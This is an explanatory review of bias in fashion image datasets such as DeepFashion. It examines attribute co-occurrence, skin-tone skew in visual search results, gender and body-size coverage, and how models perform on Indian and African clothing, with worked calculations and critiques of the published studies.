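Simple weighting did far better than feature-split, but its score may be misleading. It raised recall by 20.8 points on images with the companion, even though those images got no extra weight, probably because the model became more likely to predict the 20 attributes on any picture. False *trapeze* tags lower top-3 recall only when they push a correct attribute out of the top three. That may be why recall over all 250 attributes was slightly lower with this method (23.3%) than with the others (23.8% to 24.3%).

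Some of feature-split's improvement could have the same cause, because the method includes a weight of 5. On COCO, the weighting and the splitting did little separately but helped when combined. Kim and colleagues don't report this comparison for DeepFashion.

They tried dividing the features unequally, too. Recall without the companion was 12.2% with 1,024 features in the first part, but fell to 4.6% with 768 and 4.0% with 1,280, both worse than the standard classifier. The method helped at only one of the seven sizes tested, so it may not work on another fashion dataset.

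### Could the labels explain the gap?

The classifier clearly does worse on images without the companion's label, but the companion's absence may not be the reason.

Six of the pairs appear to be parts of set phrases: *animal print*, *French terry*, *dark wash*, *medium wash*, *sweetheart neckline* and *fit and flare*. *French* describes a knitted fabric when *terry* follows it but has no clear meaning alone, so a classifier's failure to find *french* without *terry* is not meaningful evidence that it relies on context. These pairs don't explain the gap in average recall, though. Without them, the original recall figures become 19.9% with the companion attribute and 5.5% without it, a slightly larger gap.

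The images without the companion may also be harder for other reasons. *Boyfriend* with *distressed* probably means torn jeans, while *boyfriend* alone could be a blazer or a shirt. In the experiment that removed training images with both attributes, the model should have learned that the companion rules out the attribute. Yet in the replication, recall remained higher with the companion (13.0% against 5.6%), which hints that those images are easier. This evidence is weak because the model had already learned from the removed images in its first round of training, and in the original study the same change almost closed the gap (5.4% against 4.2%).

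Missing labels are another possibility. An image of a striped dress counts as unstriped if nobody labeled it *striped*, even if it has the label *stripe* instead.

It's tempting to conclude that these errors exaggerate the bias, but if they occur at random they do the opposite. Suppose the model finds a trapeze dress with probability R₁ if it has stripes and R₀ if it doesn't, and a fraction m of the supposedly unstriped dresses really have stripes. Then

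measured gap = R₁ − [mR₁ + (1 − m)R₀] = (1 − m)(R₁ − R₀)

The measured gap is smaller than the true one, because striped dresses have got into the unstriped group and raised its score.

If DeepFashion records about 35% of true attributes, as estimated earlier, the 14 test images labelled *trapeze* and *striped* imply about 26 more striped dresses among the other 127. If the model found these at the same rate, 6 in 14, it would find about 11 of them, which is as many as it found among all 127. It might then never recognise a trapeze dress without stripes. A calculation from 14 images gives only a rough idea of the size of this effect, but it shows that label errors can hide this bias.

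Labeling errors that aren't random can create a gap in a model's scores between clothes with the same attributes. For example, two sellers might each have 100 striped trapeze dresses, but Seller A mentions each attribute 90% of the time and Seller B 30% of the time. A model that can tell their pictures apart learns these rates and gives *trapeze* a score of 0.9 for Seller A's dresses and 0.3 for Seller B's.

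| | Seller A's dresses | Seller B's dresses | Mean score for *trapeze* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled *trapeze* and *striped* | 81 | 9 | 0.84 |
| Labelled *trapeze* only | 9 | 21 | 0.48 |

The bias ratio is 0.84 / 0.48 = 1.75, even though every dress has stripes and the model doesn't use them. If Seller B mentioned only 10% of attributes but had ten times as many dresses, the ratio would be 4.7, higher than the 3.70 that Singh and colleagues found. Differences in how fully sellers describe their clothes could therefore, in principle, produce the whole effect, but nobody appears to have checked whether they do.

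A few people could quickly check for unlabeled stripes and lace, since the 20 pairs have at most 3,252 test images without the companion's label. To isolate the companion's effect, researchers could also edit the stripes out of a photograph and see whether the score for *trapeze* falls. The survey *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (2026) recommends a similar test for objects, which measures how stable a prediction is when only the background changes.

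### Breaking the link or using it

Evidence that attribute pairings vary between datasets is stronger outside DeepFashion. *A Solution to Co-occurrence Bias* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studied models that recognise pedestrians' clothes and other attributes. Short sleeves and trousers seldom appear together in PA100k, a dataset of mostly summer pictures, but do so much more often in another dataset, PETA. Even within PETA, about a sixth of the correlations between attributes differed by at least 0.1 between two groups of people. A trained network's weights closely followed the correlations in its training labels, so a network trained on summer pictures could apply their attribute pairings to winter ones.

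Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to give each attribute its own features. During training, they blend each attribute's features with those from a different, randomly chosen picture, which gives the model combinations that the dataset lacks. They report better results on test sets with new people.

Showing a model more examples of a rare attribute may not work as well. *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition as Label-Balanced Multi-Label Learning* points out that this also changes how often the model sees the attributes that accompany it. For instance, repeating all the trapeze dresses would also repeat their stripes. The paper proposes a way to balance one attribute without affecting the others.

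Another option is to generate the missing pictures. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) describes how Liang, Tureci and colleagues adapted an image generator to COCO photographs and used it to make 96,000 pictures of objects without their usual companions. Mean average precision rose from 24.1 to 29.5 on real images without the companion, and from 64.8 to 66.4 on those with it. Both results were better than feature-split's, but a gap of 37 points remained between the two kinds of image. The generated pictures also introduced new pairings, such as wine glasses with dining tables. A fashion version could produce trapeze dresses in other patterns, though Liang and colleagues didn't test clothing attributes.

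Their results also show a weakness in the bias ratio. It improved for only 3 of the 14 object types they examined, even though average precision rose overall. If a model's mean scores with and without the companion rise from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.75 and 0.25, the ratio stays at 3. If they instead fall to 0.3 and 0.15, the ratio drops to 2 and the model looks less biased. Researchers should therefore report performance in both cases as well as the ratio.

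Recent fashion research has mostly tackled related problems. *Attribute-Conditioned Multimodal Slot Factorization for Controllable Fashion Retrieval* (2026) splits a search model's representation of a garment into separate parts for category, colour, pattern and demographic. On H&M products, this model scored 0.757 for satisfying the requested attributes in the first ten results, compared with 0.714 for a model that combined text and image equally. Separating the attributes may help with unusual combinations, but the comparison doesn't measure those separately.

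Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained image generators on a part of DeepFashion with 26 attributes. They measured how much each attribute's frequency differed between the real and generated pictures. The average difference was about 1 percentage point for clear-cut attributes and nearly 5 for those that lie on a spectrum, where the result depended heavily on the classifier that labelled the pictures. But measuring each attribute's frequency separately can't reveal bias in which attributes appear together. A generator could produce the right number of trapeze dresses and striped dresses while putting stripes on every trapeze dress.

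Other teams use co-occurrence on purpose. *Holi-DETR* (Kwon, Choi and Kim, 2025) presents a detector that uses information about which garments people tend to wear together, the garments' positions relative to each other, and their positions on the body. A skirt's distance from the ankle, for example, helps distinguish a midi skirt from a long one. Together, the three kinds of context raised average precision by 3.6 points over one standard detector and 1.1 points over a stronger one.

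Co-occurrence counts help when a jacket hides most of a shirt and the rest of the outfit is the best clue. But Kwon and colleagues took the counts from the training images of the same dataset they used for testing. The counts could make predictions less accurate in a shop whose customers combine their clothes differently.

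## Which skin tones appear in DeepFashion, and do they affect visual search?

The person wearing a garment can also distort visual search results. If a shopper searches with a picture of a dark-skinned model in a floral dress, the results may show other dark-skinned models instead of other floral dresses. In *Recommendation or Discrimination?*, Khaziev, Casavant and colleagues (2019) tested for this in DeepFashion's In-Shop images, the part of the dataset for finding shop photographs of the same item.

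### From skin pixels to an angle

Khaziev and colleagues at the True Fit Corporation in Boston first had to find the skin in each picture. ModaNet has no skin labels, and two smaller datasets had inaccurate ones, so the team trained a segmentation model on its own catalogue-style photographs.

They then converted the skin's colour to CIELAB, a colour system in which L\* is lightness and b\* runs from blue to yellow. From these they calculated the individual typology angle (ITA), a measure from dermatology research:

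ITA = (180 / π) × arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*)

Lighter skin has a higher angle. If b\* is 15, a lightness of 60 gives an angle of 34°, 50 gives 0°, and 40 gives −34°.

Khaziev and colleagues sorted the images by each one's median angle into six bands, from ST1 (darkest) to ST6 (lightest). The bands describe apparent skin tone, meaning the colour of the skin in the photograph. They didn't try to label race, because they didn't know how the people photographed would describe themselves.

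| Band | Angle | Images | Share of all images | Share of front-view dresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST1 (darkest) | Below −30° | 234 | 0.45% | 0.1% |
| ST2 | −30° to 10° | 1,963 | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| ST3 | 10° to 28° | 5,904 | 11.4% | 10% |
| ST4 | 28° to 41° | 13,121 | 25.4% | 26% |
| ST5 | 41° to 55° | 21,123 | 40.8% | 46% |
| ST6 (lightest) | 55° or more | 9,395 | 18.2% | 16% |

The three lightest bands contain 84% of the 51,740 images with a measurable angle. (The paper gives 83%, probably from adding rounded percentages.) There may be even fewer dark-skinned people than the image counts imply, because the In-Shop release from Liu and colleagues has about 6.6 images per item. At that rate, the 234 images in the darkest band could show as few as 35 garments, on a handful of models.

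Dark skin tones are also scarce in other image collections. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) examined popular face datasets, including two built for testing fairness, and found that none had a significant share of the five darkest tones on a ten-tone scale. Xie, Overgoor and colleagues, in *Automated Detection of Skin Tone Diversity in Visual Marketing Communication*, measured skin brightness in pictures that 34 fashion brands posted on Instagram and Twitter between May 2019 and May 2021. On average, 10.2% of each month's images fell in their "dark" category and 2.3% in "very dark". The dark share began to rise in February 2020. These categories use a different colour measure from Khaziev and colleagues' bands, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

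Leaving aside tests of virtual try-on, discussed below, nobody appears to have published a similar audit of iMaterialist, FashionAI or Fashionpedia.

*Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019) used the same angle to measure skin tone in pictures of skin conditions. Darker skin was under-represented too, but the models' accuracy showed no trend with skin tone. The paper warns that the angle is an imperfect measure and calls for tests on more representative data.

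### Testing the search results

Khaziev and colleagues built a simple visual search system. A neural network turned every photograph into a list of numbers, and the system returned the six photographs whose numbers were closest to the query's.

They call the search fair if it has distribution parity, meaning that the results have the same mix of skin tones as the catalogue, whatever the skin tone in the query. A strict version requires this at every position in the results, but they tested a weaker one that pools all six results. They used a chi-squared test, which checks whether the counts differ from the catalogue's mix by more than chance would explain. They ran it on all the bands at once and then on each band separately.

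To measure the size of a difference, they used the risk ratio:

risk ratio = (share of results in a band when the query is in that band) / (band's share of the catalogue)

A ratio of 1 means parity. In the table below, the share of results is the catalogue share multiplied by the risk ratio.

| Query's band | Share of catalogue | Share of results | Risk ratio | Risk ratio for front-view dresses (95% interval) |
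|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST1 | 0.45% | 3.8% | 8.41 | 0 (only two images) |
| ST2 | 3.8% | 10.6% | 2.79 | 2.01 (0.97–4.19) |
| ST3 | 11.4% | 17.6% | 1.54 | 1.51 (1.27–1.81) |
| ST4 | 25.4% | 29.2% | 1.15 | 1.10 (1.00–1.20) |
| ST5 | 40.8% | 44.9% | 1.10 | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) |
| ST6 | 18.2% | 25.1% | 1.38 | 1.22 (1.07–1.39) |

In the full catalogue, all six bands differed significantly from parity. The team also applied the 80% rule from American discrimination law, treating ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable. Only ST4 and ST5 met it. However, the team notes that nobody has shown shoppers start to notice bias at this threshold.

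### How large is a ratio of 8.41?

The darkest band makes up only 0.45% of the catalogue, so a ratio of 8.41 raises its share of the results to just 3.8%. With six results per search, that is about 53 of 1,404 results, compared with about six at parity. This increase of 3.3 percentage points is the smallest of any band, and the largest is 6.9 points, for the lightest band.

The ratio is so high largely because the band is so rare. Suppose a fraction s of the results always match the query's band, and the rest are a random sample of the catalogue. If the band's share of the catalogue is p, then

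risk ratio = s / p + (1 − s)

If the search had the same small tendency to match skin tone in every band (s = 0.07), the ratios from ST2 to ST6 would be 2.78, 1.54, 1.21, 1.10 and 1.32, close to the measured ones. The ratio for ST1 would be about 16, twice what Khaziev and colleagues found. Because a uniform tendency would produce much the same pattern, their results don't show that the search reacts more strongly to dark skin than to light skin.

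The risk ratio is still useful for detecting that tendency. But for a shopper who wants to see darker-skinned models, the bigger problem is that the catalogue has so few of them.

### Why might the results match?

Khaziev and colleagues took their search features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and used DeepFashion only as the catalogue. Their experiment therefore can't show that training on DeepFashion causes this bias, and they leave the cause open. A direct test would be to train the same network on DeepFashion's labels and compare the ratios before and after.

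Repeated photographs of the same garment are a simpler explanation for part of the result. The full catalogue includes several views of each garment on the model, according to the paper, which doesn't mention excluding them from the results. An average query has 5.6 other photographs of the same item, almost enough to fill the six places. If the search finds some of them, the skin tone will usually match because the model is the same person, even though the search has found what the shopper wanted.

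A small number of these photographs would produce the ratios. The 7% of results in the calculation above is about two photographs in every five searches. For the darkest band, 3.4% would be enough, or one photograph in every five searches.

The 1,812 front-view dress images are a better test, because restricting the catalogue to one view removes most of the repeats. The ratios from ST2 to ST6 are all lower than in the full catalogue, as we would expect if repeats had inflated them. But the ratio for ST3 is only slightly lower, at 1.51, and its interval is well above 1. Repeated views therefore probably don't fully explain the ratios, although the subset could still include the same dress in several colours on one model.

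We can't tell from the dresses whether skin tone affects search for the darkest band, which has only two images. The 12 search results for those images included no one in that band, but we would expect only 0.01 such images even if skin tone had no effect. The difference was still significant in a chi-squared test, which conflicts with the very wide interval. Khaziev and colleagues attribute this conflict to a lack of data.

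Their simulations show that this is a general weakness of the test. They assumed a catalogue with 5% of images in the darkest band, a far larger share than in DeepFashion. Detecting a ratio of 0.8 across all bands took about 400 to 600 images, and doing so for a rare band took more. The test is therefore least able to detect bias against people whose skin tones are rarest in the catalogue.

The intervals for the full catalogue are probably too narrow as well. The chi-squared test treats the results as independent, but the same photographs and models can appear in the results of many searches.

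Lighting could also produce results with similar skin tones, even if the network did not use skin at all. A bright photograph gives the skin a higher angle, and the network may match it with other bright photographs. Researchers could check this by changing only the skin colour in a photograph, then only the lighting, and comparing how much each change affects the results.

Khaziev and colleagues write that they could significantly reduce the bias by removing skin pixels before the search, or by using features from fashion classifiers trained on photos of more diverse models. The success of the first method suggests that the network uses skin to some extent. But they don't report any figures, and removing the skin would also remove some information about the lighting.

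### Is parity the right goal?

Distribution parity takes the catalogue's mix of people as given. If a search of the In-Shop images had perfect parity, the chance of seeing at least one person from the darkest band in the first ten results would be

1 − (1 − 0.0045)^10 ≈ 4.4%

Pinterest instead aimed to show every range of skin tones among the top search results. Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Online Matters*, measured the share of searches that did this, excluding results without visible skin. For fashion and wedding products, they first alternated between the ranges when ranking results. In a ten-week experiment in 2020, this increased the share by 270% without reducing relevance or engagement. They later switched to a method that balances diversity against relevance, which lowered diversity slightly but raised clicks and saves by more than 5%.

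These are relative changes, and the paper doesn't give the starting level, so how often all the ranges appeared after the improvement is unclear. The results still suggest that a shop can show more varied models without losing customers' interest. But Silva and colleagues point out that ranking can't make up for people who are missing from the catalogue. In the In-Shop images, a search for a particular kind of coat might include someone from the darkest band only by showing the wrong coat.

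### How reliable is the angle?

Photographs of the same person can fall into different bands. Khaziev and colleagues show six photographs of one model whose angle ranges from −33° to 13°, which covers ST1, ST2 and ST3. They estimate a standard deviation of 6.2° between photographs of the same product, which they call conservative, and some bands are only 13° or 14° wide. If a model's angles are normally distributed around −33° with that standard deviation, about 31% of the model's photographs will fall outside the darkest band.

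Errors in the other direction matter even more because ST1, the darkest band, is so small. ST2 has eight times as many images. If poor lighting had pushed a number of images equal to 5% of ST2 into ST1, those 98 images would make up 42% of ST1's 234.

In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) measured the cheeks of 345 people with a colormeter, a device that measures skin colour under its own standard light, and photographed the same people with several cameras. Skin lightness varied considerably between photographs of the same person, and the variation shrank only when the team controlled the camera, background and surroundings more closely. They conclude that uncontrolled photographs are not an appropriate measure of skin tone. DeepFashion's shop photographs are more uniform than snapshots, but nobody measured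 the models' skin.

Shop photographs may also misrepresent skin tone systematically. *Online retail images reveal skin tone discrepancies* (2022) describes a study by Chelsea Butkowski and Lee Humphreys at Cornell University, who compared the first photo and the video in 30 dress listings from Banana Republic, Gap and Old Navy. The models' skin was significantly lighter in the photos than in the videos. If the photos are too light, an audit of them will undercount dark-skinned models. But the videos could be too dark, and the researchers say they don't know which is closer to the models' real skin tone.

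A single angle also misses some differences in skin colour. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) recommends recording hue, from red to yellow, as well as lightness, because some ethnic groups have similar skin tones but different hues. It found that yellow and dark skin were both under-represented in the face images it examined.

Measurement errors can move the search test's risk ratio in either direction. If the errors in the query and the results are unrelated, they mix photographs from different bands and pull the ratio towards 1, so the true ratio could be higher. If photographs from the same studio share an error, they may end up in the same wrong band and push the ratio up. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

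### An audit that allows for errors

Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, propose a way to audit a dataset when software has labelled most of the people. They use the Fitzpatrick scale, six skin types originally defined by how skin reacts to the sun, and merge two types that their annotators could hardly tell apart. To test whether a group's share differs from its expected share, they:

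1. Label some of the images by hand and train a model to label the rest.
2. Measure the model's accuracy, A, on images with known labels.
3. Replace a random fraction 1 − A of the model's labels with labels drawn from the expected distribution.
4. Run three statistical tests, repeat the random replacement many times and take the median p-value for each test.
5. Report a difference if at least two of the three tests find one.

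They tried this on 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 photographs of celebrities. The correction mattered because the model chose the right skin type for only 76% of the generated faces and at most 65% of the celebrities. In 135 tests of whether a group had its expected share, the method found no difference 20 times with the correction and six times without it. In 126 comparisons between men and women, the correction changed 88 verdicts, making 84 of them more lenient.

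The extra leniency is part of the design, since step 3 fills in the doubtful labels as if the dataset were balanced. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between men and women is too likely to indicate equality, and say they preferred this to discouraging people with false alarms. A finding of imbalance is therefore fairly convincing, but failing to find one isn't good evidence that a dataset is balanced.

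They haven't applied the method to fashion images, but a rough calculation suggests that DeepFashion would fail. Suppose we expect 10% of the images to be in the darkest band, and the labels are only 76% accurate. After the replacement, the band's share would be

0.76 × 0.45% + 0.24 × 10% ≈ 2.7%

This is still far below 10%, the lower end of the range that Lafargue and colleagues give for the darkest Fitzpatrick type's share of the world's population. With more than 50,000 images, the difference would be significant. The calculation is only an illustration, because that type doesn't correspond exactly to ST1.

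The correction would be less suitable for the search test because it replaces labels at random, whereas errors caused by a studio's lighting affect whole groups of photographs together.

### Asking the people in the photographs

Self-reported data can record things that a photograph can't, such as a person's ancestry, but it isn't always a better measure of skin colour. Howard and colleagues asked people the standard questions for the Fitzpatrick scale and found that the answers matched self-reported race more closely than they matched measured skin lightness. Researchers need the apparent colour in the photograph to test whether a model confuses beige cloth with skin, but they have to ask people their ancestry to test whether it works less well for some ancestral groups.

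Everyone pictured in the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), Sony AI's dataset for testing the fairness of image models, signed a consent form. Sony AI announced the dataset in November 2025 alongside a paper in *Nature* (*Introducing FHIBE*, 2025). The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. Participants received at least the local minimum wage for their time. They can withdraw later, and Sony then removes their pictures and tells users to delete the old version.

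The participants reported their age, pronouns, ancestry and natural skin tone. They also reported their apparent skin tone when each photograph was taken, so that a suntan, for example, isn't mistaken for their natural tone. DeepFashion's downloaded photographs came with product text but no such information about the people in them.

FHIBE would make several of the missing tests possible. It has about six photographs of each main participant, with information about the camera and lighting, so researchers could measure how much the typology angle varies between photographs of the same person. Each person also has an ID number, which would let a search test exclude other pictures of the person in the query. Khaziev and colleagues couldn't easily do this with DeepFashion.

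However, it isn't a fashion dataset, and the datasheet lists no labels for necklines, fabrics or patterns. Sony also rejected pictures with prominent logos. Users may add their own annotations, so a team could label the clothes and check whether a model trained on DeepFashion is less accurate for some groups. The team couldn't train an ordinary clothing model on the pictures, because the terms allow training only to detect or reduce bias.

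FHIBE has gaps in coverage too. It under-represents lighter skin tones and older people, and residents of mainland China and four American states couldn't take part. Height and weight are available only in aggregate, so researchers can't compare individual pictures by body size.

Collecting photographs this way is also expensive. Sony spent about $308,500 on the images, or $30 each, plus around $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and the data platform. At $30 per image, a dataset the size of DeepFashion would cost about $24 million. A test set can be much smaller than a training set, so obtaining consent and self-reported data is more affordable for testing fashion models than for training them.

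## How well are men, larger bodies and non-Western dress covered?

Women's clothing dominates several of the large datasets. FashionAI covers only women's clothing, and *female* is the most common label in iMaterialist. In *Garments2Look*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare datasets for virtual try-on and note that VITON-HD, one of the most widely used, covers only women and only tops. Each of its 13,679 image pairs shows a garment and a woman wearing it.

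### Do models do worse on men?

We can't tell from these counts whether models are less accurate for men. FashionAI's test pictures also show only women's clothing, so its scores don't measure accuracy on menswear. Guo and colleagues report their iMaterialist results by attribute group, not by the wearer's gender, so a model could do worse on men's necklines without lowering the reported scores much.

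Virtual try-on allows a more direct comparison of men and women. In *VTONQA* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 11 try-on systems dressed 184 people in 80 garments, and 40 volunteers scored the 8,132 resulting pictures. On a scale of 0 to 100, the systems averaged 49.8 for men and 49.7 for women, though the paper calls these figures overall quality in one place and clothing fit in another. The largest gap for any system was 1.5 points, once in favor of men and once in favor of women.

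The model published with VITON-HD, which was trained only on pictures of women, scored 26.7 for both men and women. But it was the worst of the 11 models, and a model that does badly on everyone has little room to do worse on men. The test also used everyday garments such as T-shirts, trousers and skirts. A shortage of men in the training data might matter more for suits and ties, which the test didn't include.

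### How image models pick up gender

A model can also use the wearer's gender as a clue to the clothes, possibly without seeing the wearer. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, looked for visual cues associated with gender in COCO and OpenImages, another collection of general photographs. Each time they hid parts of the pictures, they trained a new model on what was left and measured how well it could tell pictures labelled female from those labelled male.

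Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random pair of pictures, one from each group, in the right order. Guessing gives 50%. The results for COCO were:

| What the model could see | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Only the person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The scene, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| Only the positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
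| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0% |
| Only the picture's average red, green and blue | 58.0% |

The last result is the most surprising, because the three numbers contain no information about anyone's face, hair or clothes. Meister and colleagues think it occurs because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while the women are more often close to the camera and have lighter skin. In the fourth result, the rectangle still shows where the person is and how much of the picture they fill, so the result doesn't come from the scenery alone.

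One common way to reduce gender bias is to remove gender cues before training. Covering the person isn't enough, as the table shows. Meister and colleagues also examined an adversarial method, which learns to obscure features that reveal gender. About 77% of the information it removed came from the scene and the rest from the person. This is a problem for object recognition, because a tennis court may be a gender cue but also help a model predict a racket. They recommend leaving the cues in, using training methods that take gender groups into account and reporting results for each group.

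They didn't study fashion photographs, and their datasets skew male rather than female, with 69.2% of the COCO pictures and 62.9% of the OpenImages ones labelled male. Shop photographs often have plain backgrounds, which should remove some of the cues to gender. But removing the rest would be even harder, because clothing is a strong cue and a model can't learn attributes such as skirt length if the clothes are hidden.

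Even if researchers tested iMaterialist's gender predictions on garments without a wearer, the photos could still contain cues to gender, because a shop might photograph its menswear in different light or against a different background colour.

A gender cue doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate for one group, and Meister and colleagues don't claim that it does. To measure the effect on clothing recognition, researchers would need to compare a model's errors on the same garments, such as plain white shirts, worn by men and by women.

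### Body size in the industry's own pictures

Body size is harder to count than gender, because iMaterialist, FashionAI and Fashionpedia don't record it.

The fashion industry's own images are much better documented. *Cultural evolution of beauty standards* (Boucherie, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses 793,199 records of models' work between 2000 and 2024, each with at least one image. More than half were runway appearances, and the others included editorials, advertisements and magazine covers. The models' measurements came from their professional profiles, so the team didn't have to estimate body size from the pictures.

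The typical female model's size barely changed in 25 years, according to the 2025 preprint *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards*. The standard deviation of hip size rose from about 2 cm to 4 cm because of a small number of much larger models, while the middle half of the models remained as similar to each other as before. The share of plus-size models (US dress size 12 or more) rose from almost zero in the early 2010s to about 1% in 2024.

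Boucherie and colleagues compared American models with women aged 16 to 29 in a national health survey, using an estimate of body fat. For women, the formula is

relative fat mass = 76 − 20 × (height / waist)

The models averaged 18.4 and the women in the survey 38.5. For a woman 175 cm tall, these values correspond to waists of about 61 cm and 93 cm. The gap stayed at about 20 points for two decades. Even the plus-size models were smaller than the average American woman, according to the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), where Boucherie works. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna that took part, reports less change among male models, though the male sample was smaller and less consistent from year to year.

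Between 2017 and 2024, non-white fashion models were on average 4.5 times as likely as white models to be plus size. This is an odds ratio, which is almost the same as a ratio of probabilities when an outcome is this rare. If 1% of models are plus size and 44% are non-white, as in 2024, about 1.8% of non-white models and 0.4% of white models are plus size. DTU's summary reverses the comparison and says that plus-size models are 4.5 times as likely to be non-white, which is true of the odds but not of the probabilities. On the same figures, about 78% of plus-size models are non-white, compared with 44% of other models, a ratio of about 1.8.

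This overlap would make it hard to test a clothing model for bias by body size. In a random sample of 10,000 such pictures, about 100 would show plus-size models, only about 22 of them white. If the clothing model did badly on those 100 pictures, the cause could be body size or skin tone. Checking the 22 separately wouldn't help much, because at 80% accuracy the margin of error would be about plus or minus 17 percentage points.

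The study suggests that collecting more professional fashion images would add few larger people. It also suggests that the choice of sources matters, since the most and least prestigious brands both used more of the larger models than the brands in between. The study doesn't show how many larger people any training dataset contains, because its pictures are not the ones in DeepFashion or iMaterialist. Runway models may be thinner than those in an online shop, and DeepFashion also includes customers' own photographs, which probably show a wider range of bodies.

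Newer pictures might not improve coverage of larger bodies either. At the spring and summer 2026 shows in New York, London, Milan and Paris, 97.1% of 9,038 looks were on models with a US size of 0 to 4, according to Vogue Business figures reported by AFP in FashionUnited's *Thinness is back on catwalks*.

### Does body size affect accuracy?

A V-neck looks much the same in any size, so a shortage of larger bodies may do little harm to a model that classifies necklines. It is more likely to harm one that classifies length. For clothes laid flat, FashionAI defines each length as a proportion of the distance between the armpits, and larger sizes usually add more width than length. For example, a dress might be 95 cm long and 45 cm between the armpits in a small size, but 100 cm long and 65 cm across in the largest. The ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.5, so under this rule the same design could count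 as a shorter dress in the larger size. This is only a possibility, and there seem to be no published accuracy figures for DeepFashion, iMaterialist or FashionAI broken down by wearers' body size.

The online retailer Zalando has tested a related system by body shape. Customers photograph themselves from the front and side in tight clothes. Software turns each photograph into a silhouette, then estimates body measurements for size advice. *Body Measurement Prediction Fairness* (Loosley, Seifoddini and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the silhouettes were equally accurate for different customers. It measured the average distance between the predicted outline and the correct one, and used 2 mm as a deliberately strict threshold for an error that might affect the recommended size.

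Customers had given their own gender. For body shape, the team used the area of the correct silhouette divided by the height of the image. Four people from different backgrounds judged skin tone on a five-point scale, and for 62% of the images all their answers were within one step of each other. The results were:

| Compared groups | Front view | Side view |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | No significant difference | No significant difference |
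| Smallest and largest bodies | Significant, well below 2 mm | Significant, well below 2 mm |
| Lightest and deepest skin tones | No significant difference reported | Significant, well below 2 mm |

Body shape had the largest effect, but the effect was probably too small to change anyone's recommended size. The comparison for shape and skin tone used a straight line fitted to all the errors, which would miss a problem that affected the smallest and largest customers equally.

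Loosley and colleagues also searched for combinations of body shape and skin tone with unusually large errors. They found one group, people with deeper skin tones photographed from the side, in which at least 70% of images had errors of 1.7 mm or more. The group did not meet stricter criteria, and the team had too few images of people with deeper skin tones to be confident in the skin tone results.

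Zalando published these results only for a demonstration model, to avoid revealing weaknesses in its live system. The results also cover only the silhouettes, and a small error in an outline could grow or shrink in later steps. The test used people in tight clothes, so it can't show whether a model recognises the attributes of a loose dress equally well on everyone.

### Clothes without a category

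A classifier trained on DeepFashion assigns all of its probability to categories taken from retailers' product names. If none of them covers saris, it may label a sari as a dress with high confidence. The benchmark won't reveal the error, because the test images are labelled from the same list. If a shop relies on the classifier's labels, shoppers won't be able to filter for saris.

The classifier may still recognise some of the sari's attributes, such as its colour or embroidery, but other attributes are defined for a particular kind of garment. A sari is a long cloth that the wearer drapes, so "skirt length" describes how she arranged it more than how it was made.

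Rajput and Aneja (2021) collected 106,166 pictures of Indian clothing for *IndoFashion* from Google Images and Indian shopping sites. Eleven of the 15 categories are for women, including saris, and four are for men, including the sherwani, a long formal coat. They write that models trained on standard datasets "fail miserably" on such clothes, but they tested only models trained on their own pictures. A model can't name a garment that isn't among its categories, so in that sense the claim needs no experiment. But they didn't test whether models trained on standard datasets can recognise sleeves or patterns on these clothes.

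Their results show that the categories aren't especially hard to learn. Their best model classified 88.4% of pictures correctly, and the same network still reached 79.7% with only a tenth of the training pictures, about 9,000. Its typical mistake was to confuse similar garments, such as a woman's kurta (a long tunic) and a gown.

Datasets of African clothing are much smaller. *African Gender Classification Using Clothing Identification Via Deep Learning* (2025) describes AFRIFASHION1600, which has 1,600 images, each labelled with a gender and a style, such as *African blouse*. DeepFashion's public benchmark for categories and attributes is about 180 times as large.

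### Testing a DeepFashion model on African clothes

Hacheme and Sayouti (2021), in *Neural Fashion Image Captioning*, ran the kind of test that IndoFashion lacks. They collected 15,716 pictures of African fashion from Pinterest and the online marketplace Afrikrea, and volunteers labelled 8,842 of them. The researchers combined these with 78,979 DeepFashion pictures and trained a model to write captions from a fixed template, with one slot each for gender, style, colour, sleeve type and garment type. They could therefore score each attribute separately.

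They trained one version on DeepFashion alone and another on both sources. The scores below are F1 averages that give more weight to common labels.

| Attribute | DeepFashion model, Western clothes | DeepFashion model, African clothes | Model trained on both, African clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.986 | 0.848 | 0.912 |
| Sleeve type | 0.864 | 0.635 | 0.689 |
| Colour | 0.717 | 0.229 | 0.296 |
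| Garment type | 0.559 | 0.199 | 0.354 |

The DeepFashion model did worse on African clothes than on Western clothes for all four attributes. Adding about 7,800 African pictures to the training data helped with all four, and reduced the gap in garment type from 0.36 to 0.20. The garment type score on Western clothes fell only slightly, from 0.559 to 0.552. A model trained only on the African pictures scored just 0.211 for garment type on African clothes, so the DeepFashion pictures were useful too.

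A lack of African training pictures therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Colour has no obvious connection with region, yet its score fell by more than two thirds and recovered only slightly. Many African prints combine several colours, but the template allows only one, so the volunteers may have had to choose. They may also have used colour words differently from whoever labelled the DeepFashion pictures.

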